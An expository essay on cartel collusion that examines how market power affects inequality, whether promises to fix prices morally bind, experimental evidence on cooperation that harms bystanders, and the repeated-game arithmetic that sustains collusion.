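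In practice, owners are usually richer than customers. Gans, Leigh and colleagues (2019) compared the distribution of spending and corporate equity across American families. If each family's share of equity matched its share of spending, it would get back what it lost to higher prices as profits, and inequality would not change. But in 2016, the top fifth of families by income accounted for 39% of spending and held 89% of the equity. The equity figure excludes shares held through pension and investment funds. If half of the money in those funds is in domestic shares, the top fifth still holds 83% of the equity.

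Ennis, Gonzaga and Pike (2019), in *Inequality*, modelled the effects of market power in eight rich countries. They estimate that, in an average country, market power reduces the income of the poorest fifth by at least 11% and increases the wealth of the richest tenth by 12% to 21%. Cartels are only one source of market power, but these results suggest that equal weights often understate the harm cartels do.

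Unequal weights also change the best price. If a dollar matters 10% more to customers than to owners, the formula for the breaker's best cut gives a price of about 1.11, which is below cost. If it matters 20% more, the firm gives its goods away. A firm that prices below cost may therefore be acting out of concern for poorer customers, although a cash payment would usually help them more efficiently.

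Competition authorities face a similar choice of weights. May (2023), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard*, distinguishes a standard that considers only consumers from one that gives profits and consumer surplus equal weight. A modified version of the second standard gives extra weight to poorer consumers' losses.

Canada's Competition Tribunal considered such weights when two propane distributors, Superior and ICG, wanted to merge. It estimated the deadweight loss at about 3 million Canadian dollars a year and the cost savings at 29.2 million. An appeal court told the tribunal to also consider the merger's other effects. Many propane customers had low incomes, but the tribunal concluded that the savings would outweigh the harm under any reasonable weighting.

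### When an agreement between rivals helps outsiders

Agreements between rivals can also benefit people outside them, as the fishermen's catch quota does. May describes a 2023 decision by Australia's competition authority to let a group of electricity purchasers buy renewable power jointly. The authority thought the risk to competition was low because the purchasers had small market shares, and it expected the arrangement to help reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

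Calculations of surplus usually leave out people who neither buy nor sell the product. Suppose that each unit in the first market also does 4 of damage to people who live near the factories. At a price of 6, the firms make 4 units and do 16 of damage, which reduces the total from 24 to 8. At a price of 2, they make 8 units and do 32 of damage, which reduces the total from 32 to zero. The cartel price is now the price that gives the highest total, so an all-party player who counts the neighbours keeps the agreement. A player who counts only the firms and their customers cuts the price to 2, which lowers the total for everyone, including the neighbours, from 8 to zero.

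## Whether a promise to collude is binding

Many moral philosophers think a promise to collude is not binding. If they are right, someone who believes in keeping promises has no reason to act like the promise-keeper in the earlier tables.

Suppose two shopkeepers, Ada and Ben, have promised each other to charge at least 6 for goods that cost them 2, and Ada is having second thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that people owe everyone a duty not to harm them, but owe the duty to keep a promise only to those they promised. Ben can therefore release Ada from her promise, but he can't permit her to harm the customers.

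### The case for treating the promise as void

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reports the common view that a promise to do something immoral is not binding, because the duty not to do it came first. Otherwise, he says, people could escape any duty by promising not to fulfil it. He compares such a promise to a contract to do something illegal, which is invalid in law.

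According to Practical Ethics' *Promises and Consent* (2025), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that nobody can create a duty to do something immoral merely by promising to do it. One argument for this view is that people can promise away only the freedom they have. Ada was never free to harm her customers, so she could not give up that freedom to Ben. If that is right, she can cut her price without telling him.

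It is less clear which act was immoral. Ada promised to charge 6, and most people think a shopkeeper who charges 6 without consulting anyone does nothing wrong. The wrong is arranging it with Ben, so that customers have nowhere cheaper to go. Sidgwick admits that promises sometimes override what would otherwise be a duty. For example, someone who has promised all they can spare to an undeserving friend must not give it to a hospital instead, even if the hospital would otherwise have had the better claim. Ada's promise to Ben comes first if charging low prices is like giving to the hospital, but it is void if overcharging is more like theft. Sidgwick concedes that how far promises override earlier duties is "practically somewhat obscure".

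The bribed building inspector is an easier case. His duty to the tenants came with the job, before the builder offered him anything.

### Binding, but not always to be kept

Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argues that a promise to do wrong can bind. He looks for three marks of an obligation: it makes sense to act on it even without any other reason to, it rules some considerations out of the decision, and guilt is a fitting response to breaking it. He finds all three in a promise to drive the getaway car for a bank robbery. The driver could intelligibly turn up just because he gave his word, disregard the danger to himself, and feel guilty about letting his accomplices down.

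Shiffrin instead traces the driver's guilt to the wrong of presenting himself as taking on an obligation that he could not take on. Owens replies with a version of the story in which the accomplices notice that the driver is losing his nerve and release him before the robbery. Owens argues that the driver should be relieved, because he can no longer commit a certain wrong. That wrong can't be misrepresenting himself, since he had already done that. Owens concludes that it must be breaking the promise, and so the promise was binding.

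The argument relies heavily on feelings, which may be a poor guide to whether a promise is binding. If people learn a simple rule against breaking promises, as Kaplow and Shavell suggest, they will feel guilty about breaking even a promise that did not bind them.

Owens does not think that a binding promise should always be kept. Suppose someone promises a scarce drug to one group of patients and then learns that it would save more lives in another. Owens thinks that giving the drug to the second group may be fully justified and still wrong the first. The first group should not blame the person who broke the promise, but that person might well ask for their forgiveness. Similarly, Ada may be right to cut her price if the harm to customers is serious, but she would owe Ben an apology.

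Some good reasons for breaking a promise leave nothing to apologise for. Owens says that someone who is injured just before a promised holiday may stay at home without wronging anyone. The drug case is different because the promise was meant to exclude using the drug to save other people's lives. A price floor seems closer to the drug case, since its whole purpose is to stop sellers from offering customers a lower price. The promise also excludes the profit Ada could make by undercutting Ben, and that profit would not justify breaking it.

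Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed another test, under which a promise is void if the person who accepted it was at fault. Someone who accepts a promise to take part in a terrorist plot is at fault, but someone who accepts the loan of a book without knowing that it belongs to a third person is not. Owens objects that it can be permissible to accept a promise knowing that it will wrong somebody. If a friend has already promised a book to someone else, you can still ask for it and leave the friend to sort out the conflict. But Ben can't say that the harm is Ada's problem, because she has only one way to keep a price floor and he profits from it too. So Thomson's test seems to work for cartels, even if it fails in cases like the promised book.

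Moreau (2026) argues in *Objectionable Obligations* that an obligation can be genuine and still morally objectionable, for instance because it makes someone the instrument of another person's wrongdoing. That could describe Ada's position if the price floor was Ben's idea.

*Immoral Promises* (Guerra-Pujol, 2016) discusses the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which a chemistry teacher and his former student agree to make methamphetamine and split the profits. In their agreement, as in a collusion game, the duty to keep promises conflicts with the duty not to harm third parties. Guerra-Pujol complains that the main theories of promising ignore what people promise. For example, some theories base the duty to keep a promise on the expectations it creates, but Ben's expectations are just as firm whether or not the price floor hurts anyone.

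Guerra-Pujol's position is inconsistent. He says an inherently immoral promise creates no obligation, but he also says there is probably no satisfying solution because the duty to keep a promise and the duty to avoid harm have no common measure. If the promise creates no obligation, there is no duty to weigh against avoiding harm. He also suggests, more cautiously, that keeping promises may matter less than avoiding harm, in which case Ada should break the agreement.

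### What the promise was for

Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, think that both sides are partly right. In their view, the promisor already had a reason to do something for the other person's sake, and the promise turns that reason into a duty. They call this reason the point of the promise. If a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays and he starts to go deaf, her duty fades as his hearing gets worse.

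They apply this to Uma, who promises to help Theo get a job by killing a rival applicant. She has no duty to kill anyone. But the purpose of her promise was to help Theo find work, so she still owes him some legitimate help, such as proofreading his application. If a promise's purpose is immoral, the promise creates no duty at all.

What Ada owes Ben therefore depends on why she agreed to the price floor. If she agreed because he was about to lose his shop, she can cut her price but should help him another way, perhaps by sending him customers for things she does not stock. If she agreed in order to make customers pay more, she owes him nothing. Members of a cartel have an incentive to say they were helping each other, even when their aim was to raise prices.

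Riedener and Schwind also think that a promise multiplies the weight of the partner's gain, rather than adding a fixed amount, c, to the case for keeping it, as in the earlier formula. Take two players who otherwise give everyone's payoff a weight of 1, in the game where keeping the promise lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The first player adds 2 for a promise, and the second multiplies the partner's gain by 5/3. Both keep the promise until h reaches 4. If the partner's gain doubles to 6, the first player keeps it until h reaches 7, and the second until h reaches 9. If the partner gains nothing, the first player still keeps it until h reaches 1, but the second never does.

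### Weighing the duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists several *prima facie duties*, considerations that would each settle what to do if nothing else mattered. They include keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, doing good and not injuring others. Ross gives no formula for cases where they conflict, so a person has to judge which is the most pressing. Preventing a serious accident justifies missing a trivial appointment with a friend. But if keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for the person who received it, and breaking it would do 1,001 for someone else, Ross thinks the promise should be kept, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

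In the running example, this moves the switching point above h = 2, where the all-party player switches. But Ross also thinks the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to do them good, and says we should not generally steal from one person to give alms to another. The price floor injures the customers to benefit Ben, which moves the switching point back down. Ross's principles do not determine whether it ends up above or below 2.

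According to Ross, someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the other person somehow. If Ada paid Ben for all the profit he lost, she would be handing him the proceeds of the cartel, so an apology or some notice seems more fitting. Ada also has a duty, on Ross's account, to make up for past wrongs to the customers who have already overpaid, and their claim on her looks stronger than Ben's.

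Consequentialists judge acts by their results. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman, 2020) describes the simplest version of this view, on which promises matter because they create expectations and help people rely on each other. On this view, Ada should do what the all-party player does, as long as the payoffs include Ben's disappointment and any damage to trust. Preserving trust is normally an extra reason to keep a promise, but in a cartel trust lets the sellers overcharge, so damaging it does some good unless the distrust spreads to honest business.

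Ross's example of 1,000 and 1,001 units is a well-known objection to this view. Consequentialists reply that nobody can measure good so precisely, and Liberman quotes Alastair Norcross's remark that it is hard to describe a case in which breaking a promise is both obviously better and obviously wrong. A collusion game avoids the measurement problem because the experimenter can set h at 2.01, but people may not have firm intuitions about such a small difference.

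Some consequentialists judge rules instead of individual acts. Guerra-Pujol points out that they could adopt a rule that illegal promises do not bind, if that rule had the best results overall. Other consequentialists might count promise-keeping as good in itself, an idea Liberman finds in Philip Pettit's work. Counting it that way would raise the all-party player's switching point, as a positive c does.

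### Making the promise and keeping it

Ada probably should not have made the promise, whether or not she should keep it now. The philosopher Kida Lin separates these questions in *Promising to Do Wrong* with the example of a university dean who can fund one post. The history department needs it more than classics does, so the reasons for choosing history have a strength of 10 and those for choosing classics 8. But the dean promises the post to classics because her cousin would get the job there. If keeping a promise adds 5 and breaking one subtracts 5, the reasons for classics now total 13 and those for history 5. The dean seems to have made favouritism right by promising it, which is much like the absurdity that worried Sidgwick.

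Holly Smith's solution is that a promise adds nothing to the case for keeping it and only counts against breaking it. Classics then stays at 8 while history falls to 5. The dean should keep her promise once she has made it, but giving the post to history without promising anything, at 10, would have been better than either. Lin rejects Smith's argument for this scoring, but it gives a useful result in a collusion game. Take a player who gives everyone's payoff equal weight and counts breaking a promise as a loss of 2. Measured against refusing the agreement and competing, its options are worth:

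| Course of action | h = 3 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agreement and compete | 0 | 0 |
| Agree and keep | −1 | −3 |
| Agree and break | −2 | −2 |

This player refuses any agreement whose harm h exceeds 2, but once it has agreed, it keeps the agreement unless h exceeds 4. At h = 3, it would not enter the agreement but would keep it if it had already agreed.

### Three rules that disagree

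Philosophers call a theory *deontological* if it judges acts by duties or rules and not only by their results. A deontological player will not necessarily keep a cartel agreement, because "keep your word" is only one such rule. Others include "do not harm the innocent" and "obey the law".

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements to fix prices and makes them "automatically void". In the United States, ordinary price-fixing is a crime, and courts generally refuse to enforce illegal promises. Ben therefore can't sue Ada for undercutting him. That does not settle whether she has a moral duty to him, since most promises between friends are not legally enforceable either.

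Governments also reward cartel members for betraying each other. The US Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* explains that the first company or individual to report a cartel can avoid prosecution by cooperating and meeting certain other conditions. An applicant can reserve its place with a "marker", and under the department's *Leniency Policy* (2022), only one applicant at a time can hold a marker for each conspiracy. Individuals do not qualify if they coerced someone else into joining or clearly led the scheme. The policy puts cartel members in much the same position as the two bank robbers in the original prisoner's dilemma. Applicants will come forward only if they trust the government to keep its promises, and Powers says in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks* that both sides must honour their commitments.

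The three rules lead to different moves in different cases:

| Agreement | Keep your word | Do not harm the innocent | Obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal price floor that harms customers | keep | break | break |
| The same price floor where it is legal | keep | break | no guidance |
| Illegal agreement that harms no outsider | keep | no guidance | break |

The word "innocent" matters in the second rule because Ada's price cut harms Ben, who helped to plan the overcharge and so has a poor claim to the profit from it.

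Even the first rule does not always favour Ben. Ross thinks people who live in a country and use the protection of its laws have implicitly promised to obey them. Thomas Hobbes held that an earlier promise cancels a later one that conflicts with it, so Ada's promise to obey the law would cancel her promise to Ben. Owens objects that the later promise is sometimes more important. If you have promised to have lunch with one friend and then promise to help another move house, you may have to miss the lunch.

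Hobbes gives another reason Ada's promise might not bind her. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that when two people agree to trust each other and no power can enforce the agreement, a reasonable suspicion makes it void. The suspicion must come from something new, such as a sign that the other person does not intend to keep the agreement. No court will enforce a cartel, so as soon as Ada saw Ben printing new price labels, she could undercut him without breaking her word in Hobbes's sense.

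Immanuel Kant, the philosopher most associated with strict rules, does not clearly support Ben either. According to Ross, Kant thought that the duty to keep promises allows no exceptions for less strict duties, such as relieving distress. That leaves open what to do when a promise conflicts with an equally strict duty, and not harming the innocent may well be one.

### What would count as evidence of a promise-keeping rule

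An insider-only player also keeps harmful agreements, so keeping one is weak evidence unless the player stops cooperating when there is no promise.

Another way to tell a promise-keeper from an insider-only player is to reduce the partner's gain. If a player loses 1 by keeping the promise and the partner gains only 0.5, the two insiders together lose 0.5. An insider-only player therefore breaks the promise, while a strict promise-keeper still keeps it. If the partner gains nothing, a player who follows Riedener and Schwind also breaks the promise, because it no longer has a point. But Owens thinks a promise can bind even when keeping it benefits nobody.

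A player who breaks a harmful agreement may still have a promise-keeping rule. The player may think, like Shiffrin, that an immoral promise is void, or, like Ross, that a more pressing duty outweighs it. A player who keeps harmless promises against its own interest but breaks harmful ones may take promises seriously and make an exception for harm, whereas a selfish player breaks both kinds in a single-round game.

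How a player breaks the agreement is also evidence of her motives. Secretly undercutting Ben by a cent would almost double Ada's profit. If she warns Ben first, he can cut his price too, and she loses most or all of that gain. A warning is therefore good evidence that she isn't just after the money. It is weaker evidence that she values her promise, since she might warn Ben to get him to lower his price as well. Asking him to release her is better evidence, because someone who gave the promise no weight would not need to be released from it. She gives up very little by apologizing, so an apology shows less than either. Reporting the cartel to the authorities may help the customers a great deal, but the leniency policy gives selfish members a reason to do it too.

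A selfish player in a single round has no reason to refuse an agreement to collude if agreeing carries no penalty, because it can agree, let its partner charge 6, and then undercut. Refusing therefore suggests that the player cares about the customers, respects the law or fears punishment, but it doesn't show whether the player would keep an agreement it had made. People who take promises very seriously may be especially careful to refuse, because they would find it harder to back out later.

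## How people choose when their cooperation hurts a bystander

People who meet a partner only once usually cooperate less when their cooperation hurts a bystander. When people play many rounds, the harm often stops deterring them, and in one experiment it may have brought partners closer together. The evidence comes mainly from four experiments that add an outsider to the prisoner's dilemma, including one that Justus Haucap, Christina Heldman and Holger Rau describe in *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*.

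The players in these experiments cooperated or defected without making each other any promises. Their choices can reveal selfishness, loyalty to a partner or concern for an outsider, but not whether they would keep a promise.

Each cell below lists the two insiders' payoffs, then the outsider's, with the total in brackets. If only one insider cooperates, the cooperator's payoff comes first.

| Experiment | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
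|---|---|---|---|
| Zhurakhovska, highest harm (euros) | 5, 5, −4.80 (5.20) | 0, 10, −4.80 (5.20) | 2.45, 2.45, 0 (4.90) |
| Haucap and colleagues (euros) | 14, 14, 3 (31) | 8, 16, 6 (30) | 10, 10, 6 (26) |
| Van der Iest and colleagues, cartel version (dollars) | 3, 3, 0 (6) | 0, 5, 2 (7) | 1, 1, 5 (7) |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy (points) | 40, 40, 0 (80) | 12, 50, 25 (87) | 25, 25, 50 (100) |

In the first two games, cooperating never lowers everyone's combined payoff, so a player who wants to maximize that total has no reason to defect. In Johnsen and Kvaløy's game, defecting always raises the total, so the same player would defect. Participants did almost the reverse. Harm to the bystander made them defect more in the first two games, and they gradually learned to cooperate in Johnsen and Kvaløy's.

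### A single encounter

In February 2014, Engel and Zhurakhovska ran their game at the University of Bonn with 258 participants, most of them students. Zhurakhovska reports the results in her dissertation. The 188 active players each made one anonymous choice with real money at stake. Some sessions had no outsider. In the others, a third participant lost €0.30, €2.10 or €4.80 if at least one of the two players cooperated, and each player faced only one of these amounts. Players also guessed how many others in their session had cooperated, and earned up to €2 for a good guess.

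| Outsider's loss | Players who cooperated | Average guess about the others |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 50% | 50% |
| €0.30 | 35% | 43% |
| €2.10 | 20% | 41% |
| €4.80 | 12.5% | 44% |

The guesses follow from the dissertation's regression results. With about 48 players in each row, the fall from 50% to 35% could be due to chance, but the two larger falls almost certainly are not.

A player might cooperate less because the harm bothers her, or because she expects it to bother her partner and doesn't want to be the only one cooperating. Players' guesses about how many others would cooperate make the second explanation unlikely. At the highest harm, they expected 44% to cooperate, only slightly fewer than without an outsider, but only 12.5% cooperated. Among players with the same expectations, the highest harm still lowered cooperation by about 32 percentage points. Players seem to have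 thought other people cared much less about the outsider than they themselves did.

If harm to a bystander never makes anyone more willing to cooperate, the figures also divide players roughly into three types. Half defect even when nobody else is affected, out of selfishness or distrust. About 37% cooperate when nobody else is affected but defect when cooperation would cost a bystander €4.80. The remaining 12.5% cooperate either way.

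The middle group is not maximising everyone's combined payoff. Even at the highest harm, the total is €5.20 if either player cooperates and €4.90 if neither does. The outsider's loss would have to exceed €5.10 before defecting could raise the total. In the abstract of their journal article, published later in 2014, Engel and Zhurakhovska also rule out a concern for efficiency, as well as reciprocity and a dislike of unequal payoffs. They conclude that only guilt can explain the behaviour, and that people feel it most when they gain at the outsider's expense.

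### When one player can prevent the harm

In the Bonn game, a player could not protect the outsider by defecting alone, so some players may have cooperated because defecting seemed pointless. To check this, Engel and Zhurakhovska had the same people play again with new partners, and this time the outsider lost money only if both players cooperated.

Cooperation was then 21% at a harm of €0.30, 23% at €2.10 and 4% at €4.80. Even at the smallest harm, it was now clearly lower than in the sessions without a bystander. People seem more willing to protect a bystander when they can do it alone. But Zhurakhovska treats these results only as a robustness check, because the players had already made one choice, which may have influenced them.

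The 4% cooperation rate is also lower than a concern for all-party welfare would predict. At that level of harm, players expected about a third of the others to cooperate. Given this expectation, cooperating had about a one in three chance of costing the outsider €4.80 and a two in three chance of raising the insiders' joint payoff by €5.10, so on average it would have increased the total payoff of the group as a whole.

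Haucap and colleagues used the same rule in online sessions with students in Düsseldorf in early 2021. Their game doubles every insider payoff in the running example and then adds €6. The players choose a "high price" or a "low price", and if both choose the high price, the outsider loses €3. In a control version, the outsider gets €6 whatever the players choose. Of the 258 active players, 52% chose the high price in the control version and 38% when it could hurt the outsider.

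The insiders' joint gain from a second high price is €4, so a harm of €3 is too small to make an all-party player switch. Players who switched anyway may have been particularly averse to harming people, or they may just have cared about everyone else somewhat less than about themselves. Suppose a player has no particular aversion to harm, values both her partner's and the outsider's money half as much as her own, and expects her partner to choose the high price. Choosing it too costs her €2 and gives her partner €6, which is worth €3 to her, so she does it if nobody else is affected. If the outsider also loses €3, that counts as a loss of €1.50 to her, and the low price becomes the better choice.

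Haucap and colleagues found that when the high price could hurt someone, the share of women choosing it fell from 52% to 32%. The share of men barely changed, from 51% to 46%. Participants also answered a questionnaire about everyday situations that measures how prone people are to guilt and shame. When the high price could hurt someone, 22% of the women with above-average scores chose it, compared with 52% of the other women. Men's scores made no clear difference to their choices. In the control version, guilt and shame had no clear connection with cooperation. These results fit Engel and Zhurakhovska's explanation based on guilt, at least for women.

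### What the comparison group can hide

Van der Iest and colleagues got less clear results, partly because they had two comparison groups. They divided 176 students at the University of South Carolina between four versions of the dilemma. In the comparison groups, 30% cooperated when there was no outsider and 39% when an outsider received $2 whatever the players did. In the other two groups, 18% cooperated when the outsider gained from defection, as customers of a cartel do, and 29% when the outsider gained from cooperation, as consumers do when fishermen respect a quota.

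Only the difference between the version with an indifferent outsider (39%) and the cartel version (18%) was statistically significant. Harm therefore appears to cut cooperation by half when the cartel version is compared with the indifferent-outsider version, but has no clear effect when it is compared with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With about 44 students in each group, the 39% may well have been a little high by chance.

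The fishermen's version is more puzzling. If people cared about the outsider, they should have cooperated more when cooperation helped the outsider, but they did not. Van der Iest and colleagues suggest that a third party who benefits from defection gives people an excuse to do what already pays. In the fishermen's version, the third party benefits from cooperation, which costs the players money, and few people were looking for an excuse to do that.

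This problem affects all the one-shot games. Defecting protects the outsider and also earns the player more, so concern for the outsider only has to outweigh loyalty to the partner, not self-interest. Bland and Nikiforakis studied one-shot games in which players did have to pay to avoid hurting a third party. As Johnsen and Kvaløy describe the results, players accepted some cost to avoid a large harm, but ignored the harm when their own incentives to cause it were strong enough.

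In a second study, van der Iest and colleagues had Dutch students play all four versions for hypothetical points, and analysed the 73 who answered every question about the rules correctly. Average cooperation again differed little between versions. But among students who had divided points more generously with a stranger in a separate task, cooperation rose more than it did among other students as the outsider went from losing by it to gaining from it.

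Students who tried to finish ahead of the stranger cooperated less when cooperation hurt a third party, contrary to what van der Iest and colleagues had predicted. But competitive answers were rare, fewer than one in nine on average, so this result depends on a few people.

### Playing many rounds

Johnsen and Kvaløy had 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for about an hour. Half played the ordinary game. For the other half, each defection also gave 25 points to the student organisation, which looks after student welfare, exchange programmes and life on campus. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner; otherwise, everyone got a new one. Each student met about 34 partners and played an average of four rounds with each.

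| Share of choices that were cooperative | No outsider | Cooperation costs the organisation money |
|---|---|---|
| First round with first partner | 55% | 35% |
| All rounds with first partner | 44% | 23% |
| First rounds with all partners | 49% | 57% |
| All rounds with all partners | 37% | 48% |

At first, the students behaved much like participants in the one-shot games. Harm to the bystander reduced cooperation by 20 percentage points in the opening round, compared with 14 in Düsseldorf. As the students gained experience, the gap closed and then reversed. After adjusting for differences between the students, Johnsen and Kvaløy found no clear difference over the first ten partners, 16 points more cooperation in the harmful version over the next ten, and 21 points more over the last eleven. Pairs in the harmful version also cooperated for longer without a break.

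The opening drop is better established than the later rise. In the first round, the 120 students had not yet influenced one another. After that, they kept meeting people from the same room, and each version of the game had only three rooms of 20. One room that happened to settle into cooperation could have raised the average a good deal, but the significance tests treat students, not rooms, as independent. In the version published in 2021, Johnsen and Kvaløy write more cautiously that harm "tends to" increase collusion, and that experienced players cooperate at least as much as they would without the harm.

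Even the cautious version is hard to reconcile with theories in which people care about everyone's payoffs to a fixed degree. If a point was worth as much to the organisation as to a student, defecting raised the total payoff in every round. Some students seemed to defect for this reason at first, but later stopped.

### Bonds between insiders

Johnsen and Kvaløy explain the change with a model by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt. In the model, a player's satisfaction is her own payoff plus a weight (a in the earlier formula) times her partner's payoff. The weight rises if the partner's move leaves her better off than the move she expected would have, and falls if it leaves her worse off.

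Harm to an outsider then has two opposite effects. The first is that it makes cooperation harder to start. Suppose a student values the organisation's money a fifth as much as her own and is playing a single round with a partner who cooperates. If she cooperates too, she gives up 10 points, her partner gains 28 and the organisation loses 25. She cooperates if 28a is greater than 10 + 25/5, where a is the weight she puts on her partner's points relative to her own, so a must be at least about 0.54. Without the organisation, 0.36 would be enough.

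But it also makes cooperation less expected. If she thinks her partner probably cares about the organisation, she expects him to defect. When he cooperates anyway, it comes as a pleasant surprise, and her weight on his payoff goes up, perhaps past 0.54. (Repeated play also gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, in both versions of the game.)

The model explains the early part of the pattern better than the later part. Over the last ten partners, more than 60% of the students in the harmful version opened by cooperating, so cooperation can't have been much of a surprise by then. Yet the gap between the two versions was widest in this period, when it should have narrowed if bonds depend on surprise. The students may instead have learned from one another that hardly anyone minded harming the organisation, and the experiment can't rule this out.

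At the end of the hour, each student made one more choice, alone, between taking 40 points and taking 25 while sending 25 to the organisation. These are the payoffs from joint cooperation and mutual defection, but the student now had no partner to be loyal to or fear. A student who cares only about her own money and the organisation's takes the second option if she values its money at more than 60% of her own. If she chose that option after an hour of cooperating at the organisation's expense, her earlier cooperation would seem to have come from loyalty or strategy rather than indifference to the organisation. The 2018 working paper describes this choice but does not report the results.

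Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiment supported their model. According to Johnsen and Kvaløy, people who received a gift felt obliged to return the favour even when the gift was meant to influence them at someone else's expense, and the gift had a stronger effect when a third party paid for the favour. Pan and Xiao also found that people favoured someone who had given them a gift, even when this hurt a third party and lowered the total payoff.

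Experiments on bribery give weaker support. In a game by Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, players in the roles of briber and official formed lasting relationships even though these hurt the public. The harm neither deterred them much nor brought them closer together. In a later game by Abbink, bribery hurt workers who had no say. Zhurakhovska reports that Abbink concluded that reciprocity between briber and official outweighed fairness to the workers.

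Engel and Rockenbach had groups of four contribute repeatedly to a common fund while three outsiders looked on. Group members contributed no less when their contributions hurt the outsiders, and seemed to be trying to widen the gap between the outsiders' earnings and their own. The repeated games suggest that harm to outsiders does little to break up an established partnership. The evidence that it strengthens one comes mostly from Stavanger and the gift experiment.

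Women behaved differently in the Norwegian and German experiments. Johnsen told Psykologtidsskriftet, a Norwegian psychology journal, that women were mainly responsible for the collusion that hurt the student organisation. Men cooperated more than women in the ordinary game but less in the harmful one. She mentions theories that women prefer a few close relationships while men prefer many loose ones. In Düsseldorf, harm to the outsider deterred women but not men. If both results are right, women may care more about the outsider when their partner is a stranger and more about the partner once they have a relationship, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

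### Who the outsider is and what players call the game

The Bonn and Stavanger experiments differed in more than the length of the game. The outsider in Bonn was another participant, who lost money, while in Stavanger it was an organisation that missed out on a donation, which would have made only a tiny difference to its services. Many people think taking something from someone is worse than withholding a gift of the same value. The Norwegian students also belonged to the organisation, so they bore a very small part of the harm themselves. These differences might help explain why students got used to cooperating in Stavanger, but they can't explain why harm deterred them at the start.

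Delaney and Jacobson (2013) studied projects, such as a dam, that benefit the members of a group and hurt people outside it. Members paid into a common fund, and each contribution did some damage to the outsiders. Members who had more contact with the outsiders contributed less. Members of real cartels probably feel less of this restraint than people in a laboratory who can see everyone affected, because they may see each other at every trade fair while most of their customers are strangers.

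Learning a few facts about a partner is not enough to create a bond. After the first choice, Haucap and colleagues gave players new partners and told them each partner's age, gender and number of semesters at university. Cooperation in the harmful version fell from 38% to 30%, which could be chance. Among those who had cooperated the first time, 59% of the men and 44% of the women now defected, and the men mostly did so when their new partner was a woman. If players in Stavanger did form bonds, those bonds came from how their partners behaved.

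The names of the moves could also affect choices. Engel and Zhurakhovska avoided market language because participants who know that price-fixing is illegal might defect out of respect for the law. Haucap and colleagues mentioned prices but did not call the players firms. Harm lowered cooperation in both experiments, so the effect does not depend on the players thinking about cartels. Stronger language may increase the effect. Johnsen and Kvaløy report that in a bribery game by Barr and Serra, people offered fewer bribes when the harm to the public was high and the instructions described the situation as corruption.

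How a group makes decisions also affects whether it harms a bystander. Ellman and Pezanis-Christou set up firms of two people whose production decisions affected a passive third person. Firms that averaged the two members' choices were less likely to harm the third person than firms that needed a consensus or had one member in charge. With averaging, each member's choice always changes the result, so neither can think her choice makes no difference.

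### Do people value a promise for its own sake?

In many experiments, promises make people more cooperative. People may be following a norm of keeping promises, or they may keep a promise because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone who now expects them to.

Christoph Vanberg separated the two in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of participants exchanged messages before they knew which of them would decide how to treat the other, and many promised to be generous. Vanberg then gave some of the deciders a new partner, who had exchanged messages with someone else. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had been told, but the partners didn't know about it. A partner who had received a promise therefore expected as much from the new decider as from the person who had made it.

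Deciders were more generous when the promise was their own, and someone else's promise to the new partner had little effect on them. If people only wanted to avoid disappointing others, the switch should have made no difference. So at least some people give weight to their own word, apart from what the other person expects (c > 0 in the earlier formula).

Vanberg's game had no outsider, and keeping the promise hurt only the person who made it, so the result doesn't show what happens to c when keeping a promise harms an outsider. It might stay the same, as it does for a strict promise-keeper, or fall to zero, as Shiffrin's view would suggest it should.

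The closest evidence comes from Schwartz-Shea and Simmons, who in 1990 let insiders talk to each other in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation hurt outsiders. Talking made the insiders cooperate more, so the outsiders lost more and the combined payoff of both groups fell. Talking could have done this in several ways, since the insiders may have exchanged promises, come to like each other or become more confident that the other would cooperate.

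An experiment that varied both the promise and the harm could tell these apart, for instance by adding an outsider to Vanberg's game. There seems to be no such experiment on people. It would need at least four groups, one for each combination of promise or no promise and harm or no harm. If a promise raised cooperation by 20 points both when cooperation affected nobody else and when it harmed an outsider, people would be treating a promise to collude like any other. If the increase were close to zero when an outsider was harmed, they would be treating the promise as void.

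## Why a selfish player may also keep the agreement when play is repeated

In a single round, a selfish player breaks the agreement. When the same two players may meet again, a player who breaks it can lose more than they gain, because the partner can respond by breaking it too. A selfish player may therefore keep the agreement round after round without caring about the partner, the promise or the outsider.

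### What breaking costs later

In the running example, each insider earns 4 per round if both keep the agreement and 2 if both break it, and a player who breaks it alone earns 5. Suppose that after every round there is a chance d of another round with the same partner, and that the partner plays *grim trigger*, which means keeping the agreement until someone breaks it and always breaking it from then on.

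A player who breaks now earns 5 instead of 4, a gain of 1. In each later round it earns 2 instead of 4, a loss of 2. The average number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so keeping is at least as profitable as breaking when

2 × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1, which means d ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

If the chance of another round is exactly one third, the players can expect half a round more on average. At 2 per round, the expected loss from breaking the agreement is then 1, which cancels the gain of 1.

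*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition for two sellers who fix prices. Both sellers have to meet it, because the arrangement ends if either would rather undercut. The higher the price they aim for, the more patient they have to be. The paper uses a discount factor (the value a seller puts today on a dollar of next period's profit) instead of the chance of another round, but the arithmetic is the same.

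The threat is believable because once each player expects the other to break the agreement, breaking it is the best reply. Milder punishments can also work. A partner who plays *tit for tat* copies the player's last move, so a player who breaks once saves 1 but loses 3 in the next round, when the partner withholds its benefit. That deters a selfish player if 3d is at least 1, so the chance d must again be at least one third.

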